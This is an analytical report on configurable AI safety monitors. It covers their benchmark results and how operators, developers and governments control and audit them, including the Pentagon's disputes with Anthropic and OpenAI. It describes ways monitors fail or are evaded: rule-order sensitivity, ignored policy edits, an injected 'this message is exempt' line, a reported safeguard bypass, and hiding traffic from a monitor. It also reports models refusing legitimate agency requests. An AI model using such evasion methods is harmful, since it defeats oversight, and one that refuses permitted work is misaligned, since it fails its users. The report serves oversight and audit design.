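The order of the rules also affected DynaGuard's accuracy. On another set of policy tests, it was 81.7 percent with the rules in their original order and averaged 74.2 percent over three orderings. Sorting a policy's rules alphabetically could therefore change the verdicts, even with the wording unchanged. Li, Zhao and Xiao designed these tests to show why their own competing monitor was needed, so they had a reason to look for weaknesses, but others can easily repeat the experiment.

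Longer reasoning helps some models follow a policy but makes them much slower. In the image tests, reasoning raised Qwen3.5-35B's pair score from 18.6 to 29.8 but increased the time per image from about 0.1 seconds to 13 seconds. PolicyShiftGuard did worse when it was trained to reason before answering.

The people or models that label the training data add their own interpretation. GPT-4o labelled DynaBench's training conversations one rule at a time, and human reviewers agreed with its labels on 92.6 percent of a difficult sample. Agreement was lower on severity. Before training FlexGuard, Ding and colleagues compared three models as labellers and chose Doubao-1.6-Pro, which agreed with human annotators on user prompts 69.9 percent of the time, compared with 55.6 percent for DeepSeek-R1 and 51.8 percent for GPT-5. Choosing GPT-5 would have trained the monitor on a different standard of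 severity, and an operator couldn't have seen that from the settings.

Often nobody has deliberately chosen a monitor's "hidden policy", though the term may suggest secret control. One company trains the base model, another group collects the examples, a third company's model labels them, and the firm that sells the monitor may know little about any of this. The developer is still far better able than the operator to investigate and to retrain the monitor.

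### Tightening and loosening

SingGuard's developers at Ant Group tried to prevent the shortcut by training the model on the same content under opposing rules. They widened a rule, narrowed it or added an exemption, then relabelled the content. A label could change from unsafe to safe after a new exemption, or the reverse after a wider ban. They also shuffled, shortened and reworded the rules so that the model couldn't rely on familiar rule titles.

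Their test has 2,000 examples in four equal groups. This table shows the percentage of correct verdicts for SingGuard's slow mode, which reasons through the rules one by one, and for Qwen3-VL-8B, a general-purpose model:

| Verdict under the default rules | Verdict under the operator's rules | Qwen3-VL-8B | SingGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 52.4 | 75.8 |
| Safe | Safe | 94.4 | 91.6 |
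| Unsafe | Safe | 73.8 | 72.2 |
| Safe | Unsafe | 38.0 | 57.0 |

The training raised the success rate from 38 to 57 percent when the operator tightened the rules. It didn't help when the operator loosened them, since the difference between 73.8 and 72.2 percent is small enough to be chance. SingGuard wrongly flagged only slightly more safe content than Qwen, so most of the gain under the tighter rules came from better detection of what they forbade.

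Even after training on about three million examples, SingGuard failed to enforce new restrictions 43 percent of the time. If a school banned a new dare, the classifier might therefore miss many violations. It failed to apply new exemptions, such as one a clinic might need, 28 percent of the time. These results come from one family of models on its makers' own test, so other classifiers may well behave differently.

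The difference matters for floors and ceilings. A regulator that adds a category relies on the monitor to follow an edit that tightens the policy, while a rule protecting complaints about a manager works only if the monitor follows an edit that loosens it. A single average for policy-following would not show that a monitor follows one kind of edit well and the other poorly.

### Several policies at once

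OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a test in which a model receives several policies together and must classify each text under all of them. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model got 46.3 percent right and the smaller one 43.6 percent. OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner got 52.2 percent and GPT-5 Thinking 43.2 percent.

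Those figures look terrible, but the measure is severe. If the model judges a text correctly under nine policies and wrongly under the tenth, it gets no credit for that text. Suppose it is right with probability $q$ under each of $k$ policies and its mistakes are independent. Its chance of getting everything right is

$$q^k$$

If mistakes were independent across policies, 46.3 percent would correspond to about 92.6 percent accuracy on each of ten policies, or 85.7 percent on each of five. These figures are only illustrations, because OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies and real mistakes tend to cluster. For a company that uses a single policy, the result doesn't imply a failure rate of more than half.

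The severe measure suits some products. A platform that applies ten policies and takes a different action under each needs all ten verdicts to be correct. The extra training also clearly helped, because the general-purpose model that OpenAI built the larger monitor from got only 32.5 percent right. The test doesn't show whether a verdict changes when a customer edits the policy. A model that had learned OpenAI's usual definitions during training could do well on OpenAI's policies without making much use of a customer's definitions.

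OpenAI also reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, particularly on complex risks. An operator may therefore have to choose between a monitor whose policy was fixed in training and a somewhat less accurate one whose policy it can edit. Only an operator with enough labelled examples to train its own classifier can have both accuracy and control over the policy.

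The policy also shares the prompt with text written by the person being checked, which can interfere with the monitor's instructions. OpenAI tested whether a user's message could make its gpt-oss-safeguard models say "access granted" when their standing instructions forbade it. The larger model passed 72.8 percent of these tests and the smaller one 51.2 percent, each lower than the general-purpose model it came from. The tests used ordinary chat, for which OpenAI doesn't recommend these models, so the rates may differ in moderation. But a user could try the same trick on a monitor by adding "this message is exempt under the policy" to a message.

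An operator can't fully rely on the model's written reasoning to catch failures to follow the policy. OpenAI warns that it can include invented content that doesn't reflect the operator's policy. The reasoning may still help find a badly worded rule, but a changed verdict is much stronger evidence that an edit worked.

### Agents with a hundred rules

Exact wording matters even more in policies for AI agents, because an ordinary action, such as sending a document, may be fine in one company and forbidden in another. If an agent tries to delete a customer's record and the database blocks the deletion, the agent has broken a rule against attempting deletions but not one against completing them. In September 2026, Feng and colleagues tested this kind of judgment with AdaptiveSafety, a set of 1,000 examples with policies of 1 to 100 rules. Some examples change only a permission, and others change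 only what the agent did.

AdaGuard-8B classified 89.5 percent of the examples correctly. It identified exactly the right set of broken rules in 77.1 percent, which is hard to do when a policy has dozens of rules. Its accuracy was still 88.4 percent on policies with 51 to 100 rules. GPT-5.2 caught more of the violations, 93.8 percent against AdaGuard's 82.2, but it raised many more false alarms and identified the exact set of broken rules only 52.7 percent of the time.

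### Whose test is it?

Feng and colleagues ran several monitors on both AdaptiveSafety and DynaBench, which makes it possible to see how well each one does away from home:

| Accuracy, percent | AdaptiveSafety | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
| Flagging nothing | 50.0 | 50.8 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, fixed categories | 58.9 | 51.9 |
| DynaGuard-8B, 2025 | 64.1 | 80.1 |
| AdaGuard-8B, 2026 | 89.5 | 76.8 |
| GPT-5.2, general-purpose | 76.1 | 83.1 |

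AdaGuard beat DynaGuard by 25 points on a test written by AdaGuard's makers but lost by 3 points on DynaBench, which DynaGuard's makers wrote. AdaGuard's training data was made in the same way as its makers' test. DynaGuard's makers generated most of its training conversations automatically but built DynaBench separately, with much more manual work. AdaGuard's DynaBench result is therefore a better guide to what a new customer should expect than the 89.5 percent it scored on its makers' test. GPT-5.2, whose makers wrote neither test, came first on one and beat DynaGuard comfortably on the other.

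FlexGuard, PolicyShiftGuard and SingGuard also achieved their best-known results on tests their own makers designed. This is reasonable, because researchers often build a benchmark after noticing a weakness and then try to fix that weakness. But they also choose the rules, the labels and their competitors' settings. Many of the labels come from other AI models, so a high score partly measures agreement with those models.

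Tests by rivals have the opposite bias, though they can still confirm a result. Feng and colleagues measured an F1 of 77.3 for DynaGuard-8B on DynaBench, slightly above the 73.1 its makers had reported. The failure of fixed-category monitors is also well supported, since several competing groups found it in different kinds of content. The evidence on which newer monitor follows policy best is much weaker, and no one in these studies tested them on an operator's real edits.

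### Edits that fail and edits that work

A classifier that ignores its policy harms operators with legitimate needs. Suppose a clinic exempts psychiatrists' risk assessments, so that 1,000 notes the monitor used to flag should now pass. If the monitor changed its verdict as rarely as DynaGuard did after a rule was deleted, it would still flag 640 of them. The clinic would appear to have control, and people might blame its staff for the setting, even though the flags resulted from training data the staff had never seen.

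Regulators can make the same mistake when they read a policy instead of testing it. Fernway could add a strict rule on passive wishes to die, show the text to an official and believe it had complied. If the monitor enforced new restrictions only 57 percent of the time, as SingGuard did, many users would still get no crisis message.

But the clinic's problem would protect some of Fernway's users if the company acted in bad faith. Suppose 1,000 messages a month triggered a crisis message because of Fernway's rule on passive wishes, and the company deleted that rule. At DynaGuard's rate, 640 would still trigger one. At the 82 percent rate that Qwen3-4B achieved with reasoning, 180 would, and with a monitor that always followed its policy, none would. These rates come from other kinds of text, so they can't predict what would happen at Fernway. But a harmful edit is more effective when the monitor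 follows its policy reliably, as the clinic wants it to.

Deliberately leaving a monitor slightly unresponsive to policy edits would be a poor safeguard, because it would obstruct the clinic as much as Fernway, and nobody could predict which edits the monitor would fail to apply. A developer that wants to keep a protection should make it a published, fixed rule.

Operators can test whether their monitor follows a policy edit. Before relying on an edit, Fernway could collect 200 messages that the edit should affect and 200 similar ones that it shouldn't, and run them all under the old and new policies. A message in the first group would count as a success only if both verdicts were correct, and one in the second only if the verdict stayed the same. Rerunning the new policy with its rules in a different order would show whether the results depended on that order.

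Fernway would need to repeat the test whenever the developer changed the model. A harmful policy edit that an older classifier mostly ignored could take full effect after an upgrade, with no further change to the policy.

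## Can limits on configuration be enforced?

A published, fixed rule still needs someone who can stop an operator from breaking it. Suppose Fernway's developer forbids customers to remove the monitor's self-harm category. The limit will hold only if the developer meets three conditions:

- The developer runs the monitor, so Fernway can't edit the settings on its own.
- The developer has a contractual right to keep or change the settings, so Fernway can't demand a looser filter as part of the service.
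- The developer can see what the monitor sees, so it would notice if Fernway stopped sending it late-night conversations.

A developer's limit on configuration is considerably weaker if the developer doesn't run the monitor, has no right to object to changes, or can't see the traffic. A developer that runs the monitor but has promised to adjust it on request can't refuse a change. One that has every formal right but can't see the traffic may never learn that Fernway broke the rule. A developer that can see a breach, but neither runs the monitor nor has a right to object, can only complain.

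The same conditions apply to a head office that sets a floor in a cloud product, and to a regulator. Regulators rarely run a monitor themselves, so they need powers to inspect and fine.

### Hosted and downloaded monitors

OpenAI's moderation endpoint is a hosted monitor, since it runs on OpenAI's own computers, while Llama Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard are open-weight.

| | Hosted monitor | Open-weight monitor |
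|---|---|---|
| Who can change the model | Developer | Operator |
| What binds the operator | The contract and the software | The licence |
| What the developer sees | Whatever the operator sends | Nothing |
| What the developer can do about a breach | Refuse requests or close the account | Sue, if it finds out and the licence forbids the change |

An operator with its own copy can delete a category, retrain the model, ignore its verdicts or switch it off. A licence can forbid all this, but it deters only an operator that expects to get caught. Let $G$ be what the operator gains from loosening the monitor, $L$ what it loses if the developer finds out, and $q$ the probability of that. The licence deters a purely self-interested operator only if

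$$q > \frac{G}{L}$$

If Fernway would gain $100,000 by breaking a limit and lose $2 million if caught, then to deter it the developer needs at least a 5 percent chance of finding out. Even that can be hard to achieve, because deleting a line in a private copy leaves no public trace.

A downloaded monitor has advantages for honest operators. A clinic can keep patients' records on its own computers, and the developer can't suddenly change the monitor. An inspector could also approve a specific copy and check a year later that the clinic still uses it.

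Hosting isn't enough on its own either, because a hosted monitor checks only the text it receives. Fernway could send it only the daytime conversations. The developer can enforce limits much more effectively if it also supplies the chatbot's model, because it can then check every request the model answers. Fernway would have to change models to avoid these checks, which is much harder than editing a line.

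### Anthropic's two restrictions

The Pentagon's contracts with AI companies are a severe test of these conditions, because the Pentagon is an operator with more money and legal power than any developer, and it works on classified networks that outsiders can't enter. In July 2025 it signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026).

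The military was already using Claude Gov, a set of Anthropic models for national security work, through other companies' platforms. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes Claude Gov's safeguards in a list of facts that neither side disputes. Commercial Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov had only a limited monitor, which recorded a risk score for each prompt but couldn't block anything, and Anthropic couldn't see the scores.

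Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. But Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the policy and couldn't directly see how the military used Claude. It relied on a contractual promise and whatever refusals it had trained into the model. The Intercept reports that when Bloomberg asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether the military had used the company's tools in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he didn't know.

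Government customers, like clinics, can have good reasons to want looser settings. In 2025, commercial Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the agency to fix this.

The dispute began in the fall of 2025, when the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services.

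Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to the court's account, he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it did not, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would cut it off from defence work, or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation and barred defence contractors from doing business with it.

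### Who decides what is lawful?

The government argues that elected leaders and the law should decide how the military uses AI. Trump wrote that the decision belonged to the commander-in-chief and the people he appoints. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes the practical argument that a military faces uncertainty if a supplier it depends on reserves control over lawful uses. On this view, a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but shouldn't keep control of the system after selling it. The Pentagon also denies that it wants to break the law. Emil Michael, its lead negotiator, said that it conducts no unlawful domestic surveillance, with or without AI.

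Some critics of military AI share part of this worry. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, told The Intercept that private companies shouldn't make decisions in war that are ultimately obligations of the state (*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, 2026). She was equally worried about a model with few safeguards.

Amodei accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. He defended the restrictions partly on engineering grounds, since Anthropic had trained and tested Claude and didn't consider it reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. His other reason was a gap in the law. Axios' *OpenAI-Pentagon deal faces same safety concerns that plagued Anthropic talks* explains that the government can legally buy Americans' location, browsing and financial data from brokers. Anthropic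 feared that AI could turn this collection into mass surveillance, and wanted the contract to prohibit such surveillance.

The government has the better claim to decide what the military may do, because Anthropic is unelected and a commander can't plan an operation around a filter that a company might tighten at short notice. But this doesn't oblige a company to sell a tool for every lawful purpose. In practice, "lawful" also means whatever the department's lawyers consider lawful until a court disagrees, and people under secret surveillance are unlikely to be able to challenge it in court. Congress could settle the question of purchased data by passing a statute that binds every supplier and every future defence secretary. It had made little progress on military AI when Google signed its own deal with the Pentagon, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon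 strike deal*.

### OpenAI keeps its safety stack

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. OpenAI accepted the "all lawful purposes" standard but claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit".

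OpenAI says it meets all three conditions for a limit to hold. It says it runs the models and safeguards in the cloud, keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack, and has security-cleared staff involved in the work. It also says it can independently verify that the Pentagon doesn't cross the red lines, "including running and updating classifiers". Its remedy for a breach is to terminate the contract. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thought Anthropic had perhaps wanted "more operational control than we did". But by OpenAI's own description, it has far more technical control than Anthropic had over Claude Gov.

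The published contract wording is weaker than the red lines. It bars the system from "independently" directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The original surveillance clause covered only "unconstrained" monitoring of Americans' private information. After a public backlash, OpenAI announced new wording on 2 March that forbids intentional domestic surveillance, including through commercially acquired personal data. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the next day that the two sides had agreed on the change but had not formally signed it.

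Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, doubts that this wording would restrain the Pentagon much. She teaches government procurement law at George Washington University and makes several objections:

- The new ban begins "Consistent with applicable laws", which she reads as leaving the interpretation to the Pentagon.
- The word "intentionally" could exclude information about Americans that turns up during some other task.
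- OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood at signing, but nobody can check how that works without the full text.
- A contractor's remedies usually arrive months or years after the disputed use, and termination can't undo what has already happened.

Suppose an analyst asks the model to sort purchased location data and list everyone who visited a certain mosque. The Pentagon could say that it is looking for a foreign agent, so any information about Americans is incidental. OpenAI might disagree, but the analyst would have the list before anyone resolved the dispute.

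A classifier could block the request immediately, which is why Tillipman thinks the safety stack may be the most meaningful protection in the deal. But if it blocks something the Pentagon considers lawful, the published terms don't settle whose decision prevails. In a January memo, Hegseth told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints" that may limit lawful military applications. Tillipman reads this as covering technical safeguards as well as contract terms. Altman told his staff he hoped good models would keep the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them". On that reasoning, the Pentagon's tolerance depends partly on how much better OpenAI's models are than its rivals'.

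OpenAI's claim that it can verify its red lines is also too strong. A classifier can check the analyst's request but not the purpose behind it, and the analyst doesn't have to mention that the people in the data are Americans. Cloud-only deployment keeps the model off a drone that has lost contact with its base, but a model in the cloud can still help choose targets. Tillipman cites a *Washington Post* report that Claude was proposing targets in the Iran campaign.

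### Google's adjustable settings

A source confirmed to Axios that Google also agreed to "all lawful use". The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that Google had agreed to adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request too, but this report rests on a single unnamed source and may be wrong or incomplete. Google says it still holds that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight".

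If the report is right, Google could run every filter itself and still have no power to keep any of them in place. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, complained publicly that Google "can't veto usage". The Pentagon could reply that the arrangement is meant to work this way, because the military knows which refusals interfere with its work.

| | Anthropic's Claude Gov | OpenAI, by its own account | Google, as reported |
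|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the monitor | Couldn't block prompts | Yes, in the cloud | Unclear |
| Right to keep the settings | Could ban uses by contract | "Full discretion", beside an "all lawful purposes" clause | No, adjusts them on request |
| Sees what the monitor sees | No | Says it can verify use | Unclear |

The demand may spread beyond the military. Tillipman reports that the General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, has drafted a clause against AI systems that refuse requests because of a supplier's discretionary policies. Under such a clause, a supplier might struggle to keep even a sensible filter on a system used in a benefits office.

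### What the released records show

OpenAI didn't publish its contract. When critics asked for it in March, an OpenAI executive, Katrina Mulligan, answered that she didn't agree she was "obligated to share contract language", as The Intercept (2026) reported. The outlet then sued for the Pentagon's records under the Freedom of Information Act and in September published what it had found in more than 400 heavily redacted pages. (It is also suing OpenAI over copyright.)

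One document lists "OpenAI Mission Models" among the things OpenAI was to deliver, and defines them as national security models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says this was an early draft, that it rejected the wording, and that the signed contract doesn't contain it. The Pentagon says none of its active contracts with OpenAI contains the phrase.

But the government's account of the document changed. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and the pages weren't marked as drafts. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. Days after that, the lawyer said it wasn't the final version and promised to send the correct one, without giving a date. The document is good evidence of what the Pentagon wanted but weak evidence that OpenAI agreed to supply it.

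A low refusal rate might not involve the monitor at all. OpenAI's security models showed earlier that training can affect refusals much more than the filters around a model do. OpenAI could keep full discretion over its classifiers and still build a model that rarely refuses, but it would then have to rely mostly on the classifiers to block harmful requests.

The contract of 27 February also has a section on these mission models and one called "System Oversight", but the government blacked out the entire text of both. The oversight section might confirm or limit OpenAI's control over the safety stack. The released papers on Google and xAI contain no such section, but the government hadn't yet released their contracts for classified networks, so we can infer little from its absence. Under one legible clause, OpenAI will place engineers with military units, including combatant commands. They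 might notice misuse that a classifier misses, but their job under the clause is to help the military use the system.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged its exclusion in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. She found that it had also denied Anthropic a fair process, and that Anthropic didn't meet the legal definition of a supply chain risk. The Pentagon remains free to choose another supplier. Her order notes that the government was first worried about secret access to deployed models, and that nobody disputes that Anthropic lacks such access.

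The other case went to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., which refused in April to suspend the designation while it considered the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September the judges ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to withhold functions the military needs, because the company builds restrictions into the model. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that the law depends on a company's actions, not its motives.

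Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her view that the law doesn't reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Distinguishing disclosed restrictions from hidden ones seems the better approach for monitors, because a buyer who knows about a restriction can test it, plan around it or buy something else. A hidden restriction can cause a failure without warning.

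The two rulings are compatible even setting aside the different laws, because a company that can't change a deployed model still trains the next version. But under the majority's reasoning, the more control a developer keeps in order to meet the three conditions, the more reason a government customer has to call it unreliable. OpenAI's stated right to update its classifiers seems to give it more power to interrupt an operation than Anthropic had with Claude Gov.

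The September ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and stop contractors from using it in their defence work, but it doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, arguing that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could cover every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). By 20 November the full court hadn't decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected it to take the case because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

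### When the government wanted a stricter filter

In June 2026 another part of the same administration complained that one of Anthropic's safeguards was too weak. Three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the government ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals' access to that model and to a related, less restricted model, Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

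The order gave no details. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass the model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had reported a way past one of the cyber safeguards. Anthropic considered the findings minor because less capable models could find the same software flaws. It still trained a classifier to recognise the technique, and the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June. Lacsina reports in *Claude Fable 5 is back after US ban. Here's what changed* that the classifier blocked the technique in more than 99 percent of Anthropic's tests but might also flag legitimate coding requests.

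The suspension was therefore about how well a safeguard worked, not a setting that a customer had loosened. The government neither ran the classifier nor had a contract covering it, but it got a stricter classifier because it could stop Anthropic from offering the model. That power is effective but crude, since using it also cut off every customer who had never tried to bypass anything.

### Checking a configuration

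Each of these disputes would be easier to judge if outsiders could check the settings. A log of changes is the cheapest method. Every entry should record who changed what, when and why, and should cover the action and the destination of alerts as well as the policy and threshold. To stop Fernway from rewriting old entries, software can give each entry $e_n$ a fingerprint that also depends on the previous fingerprint:

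$$h_n = H(h_{n-1}, e_n)$$

Here $H$ is a hash function, which turns any text into a short code that is practically impossible to forge. Changing an entry from March would alter every code after it, and if Fernway gives an auditor the latest code every day, the auditor would notice.

The log shows only the changes that someone entered. Fernway could leave its monitor unchanged but edit the chatbot's software to discard the alerts, or have some conversations bypass the monitor. A developer could also replace the model behind a hosted service, which would change how the monitor behaves even though every entry in Fernway's log stayed accurate. The reasons entered for a change are easy to falsify too, as the minutes at U.S. Bank showed.

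Tests from outside can catch changes that the log leaves out. Suppose Fernway secretly loosens its monitor on a share $d$ of nights, and an inspector sends test messages on $k$ nights chosen at random. If a test on a loosened night always reveals the change, the probability of missing it is

$$(1-d)^k$$

If someone loosens the monitor on one night in ten, a single test misses the change 90 percent of the time. Twelve tests all miss it 28 percent of the time, and 30 tests all miss it about 4 percent of the time.

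The inspector also needs test messages that would reveal the change. If Fernway raises its threshold from 0.05 to 0.20, only messages that score between those numbers get a different verdict. If 4 percent of the possible test messages fall in that range, a random sample of 50 has a 13 percent chance of containing none of them. An inspector with access to the scores could choose messages in that range, as U.S. Bank's staff did when they sampled items just outside the caps. A tester with an ordinary account can't see the scores.

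InfoCom's *Οι ΗΠΑ άρουν τους περιορισμούς στα μοντέλα Fable 5 και Mythos 5* (2026) reports that government testers examined Fable 5's safeguards before and after the June repair. Running the same attacks against both versions is a good way to measure a change, but a passed test covers only the attacks that were tried. Before the launch, Anthropic, the American and British governments and several private organisations had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards, yet three days after it officials were worried about a bypass.

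Inspectors can't open ordinary accounts on a classified network, so someone with a security clearance would have to run the tests, perhaps an inspector general or congressional committee staff. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to verify AI systems before the Pentagon awards a contract. A check at that stage would help, but it can't detect whether someone loosens a filter six months later.

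A contract could require notice of later changes, such as two weeks' warning before anyone loosens a setting and a report within a day after an emergency change. Notice is the weakest protection against bad faith, because someone who wants to hide a change won't announce it. Even an honest notice can mislead, since "We have reduced false alarms" might describe either the clinic's exemption for psychiatrists' notes or Fernway's decision to ignore passive wishes to die.

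A useful notice would therefore include the results of running an agreed set of messages through the old and new versions. If 40 messages went from flagged to allowed, the recipient could read them before the change took effect. Reading them would take an hour or two, which even a busy developer could manage for its riskiest customers.

Notice also goes only to the people the contract names. If OpenAI loosened a classifier at the Pentagon's request, both parties would already know. The person whose location data the analyst wanted to search wouldn't hear about it, and neither would a court or Congress unless a law required someone to tell them.
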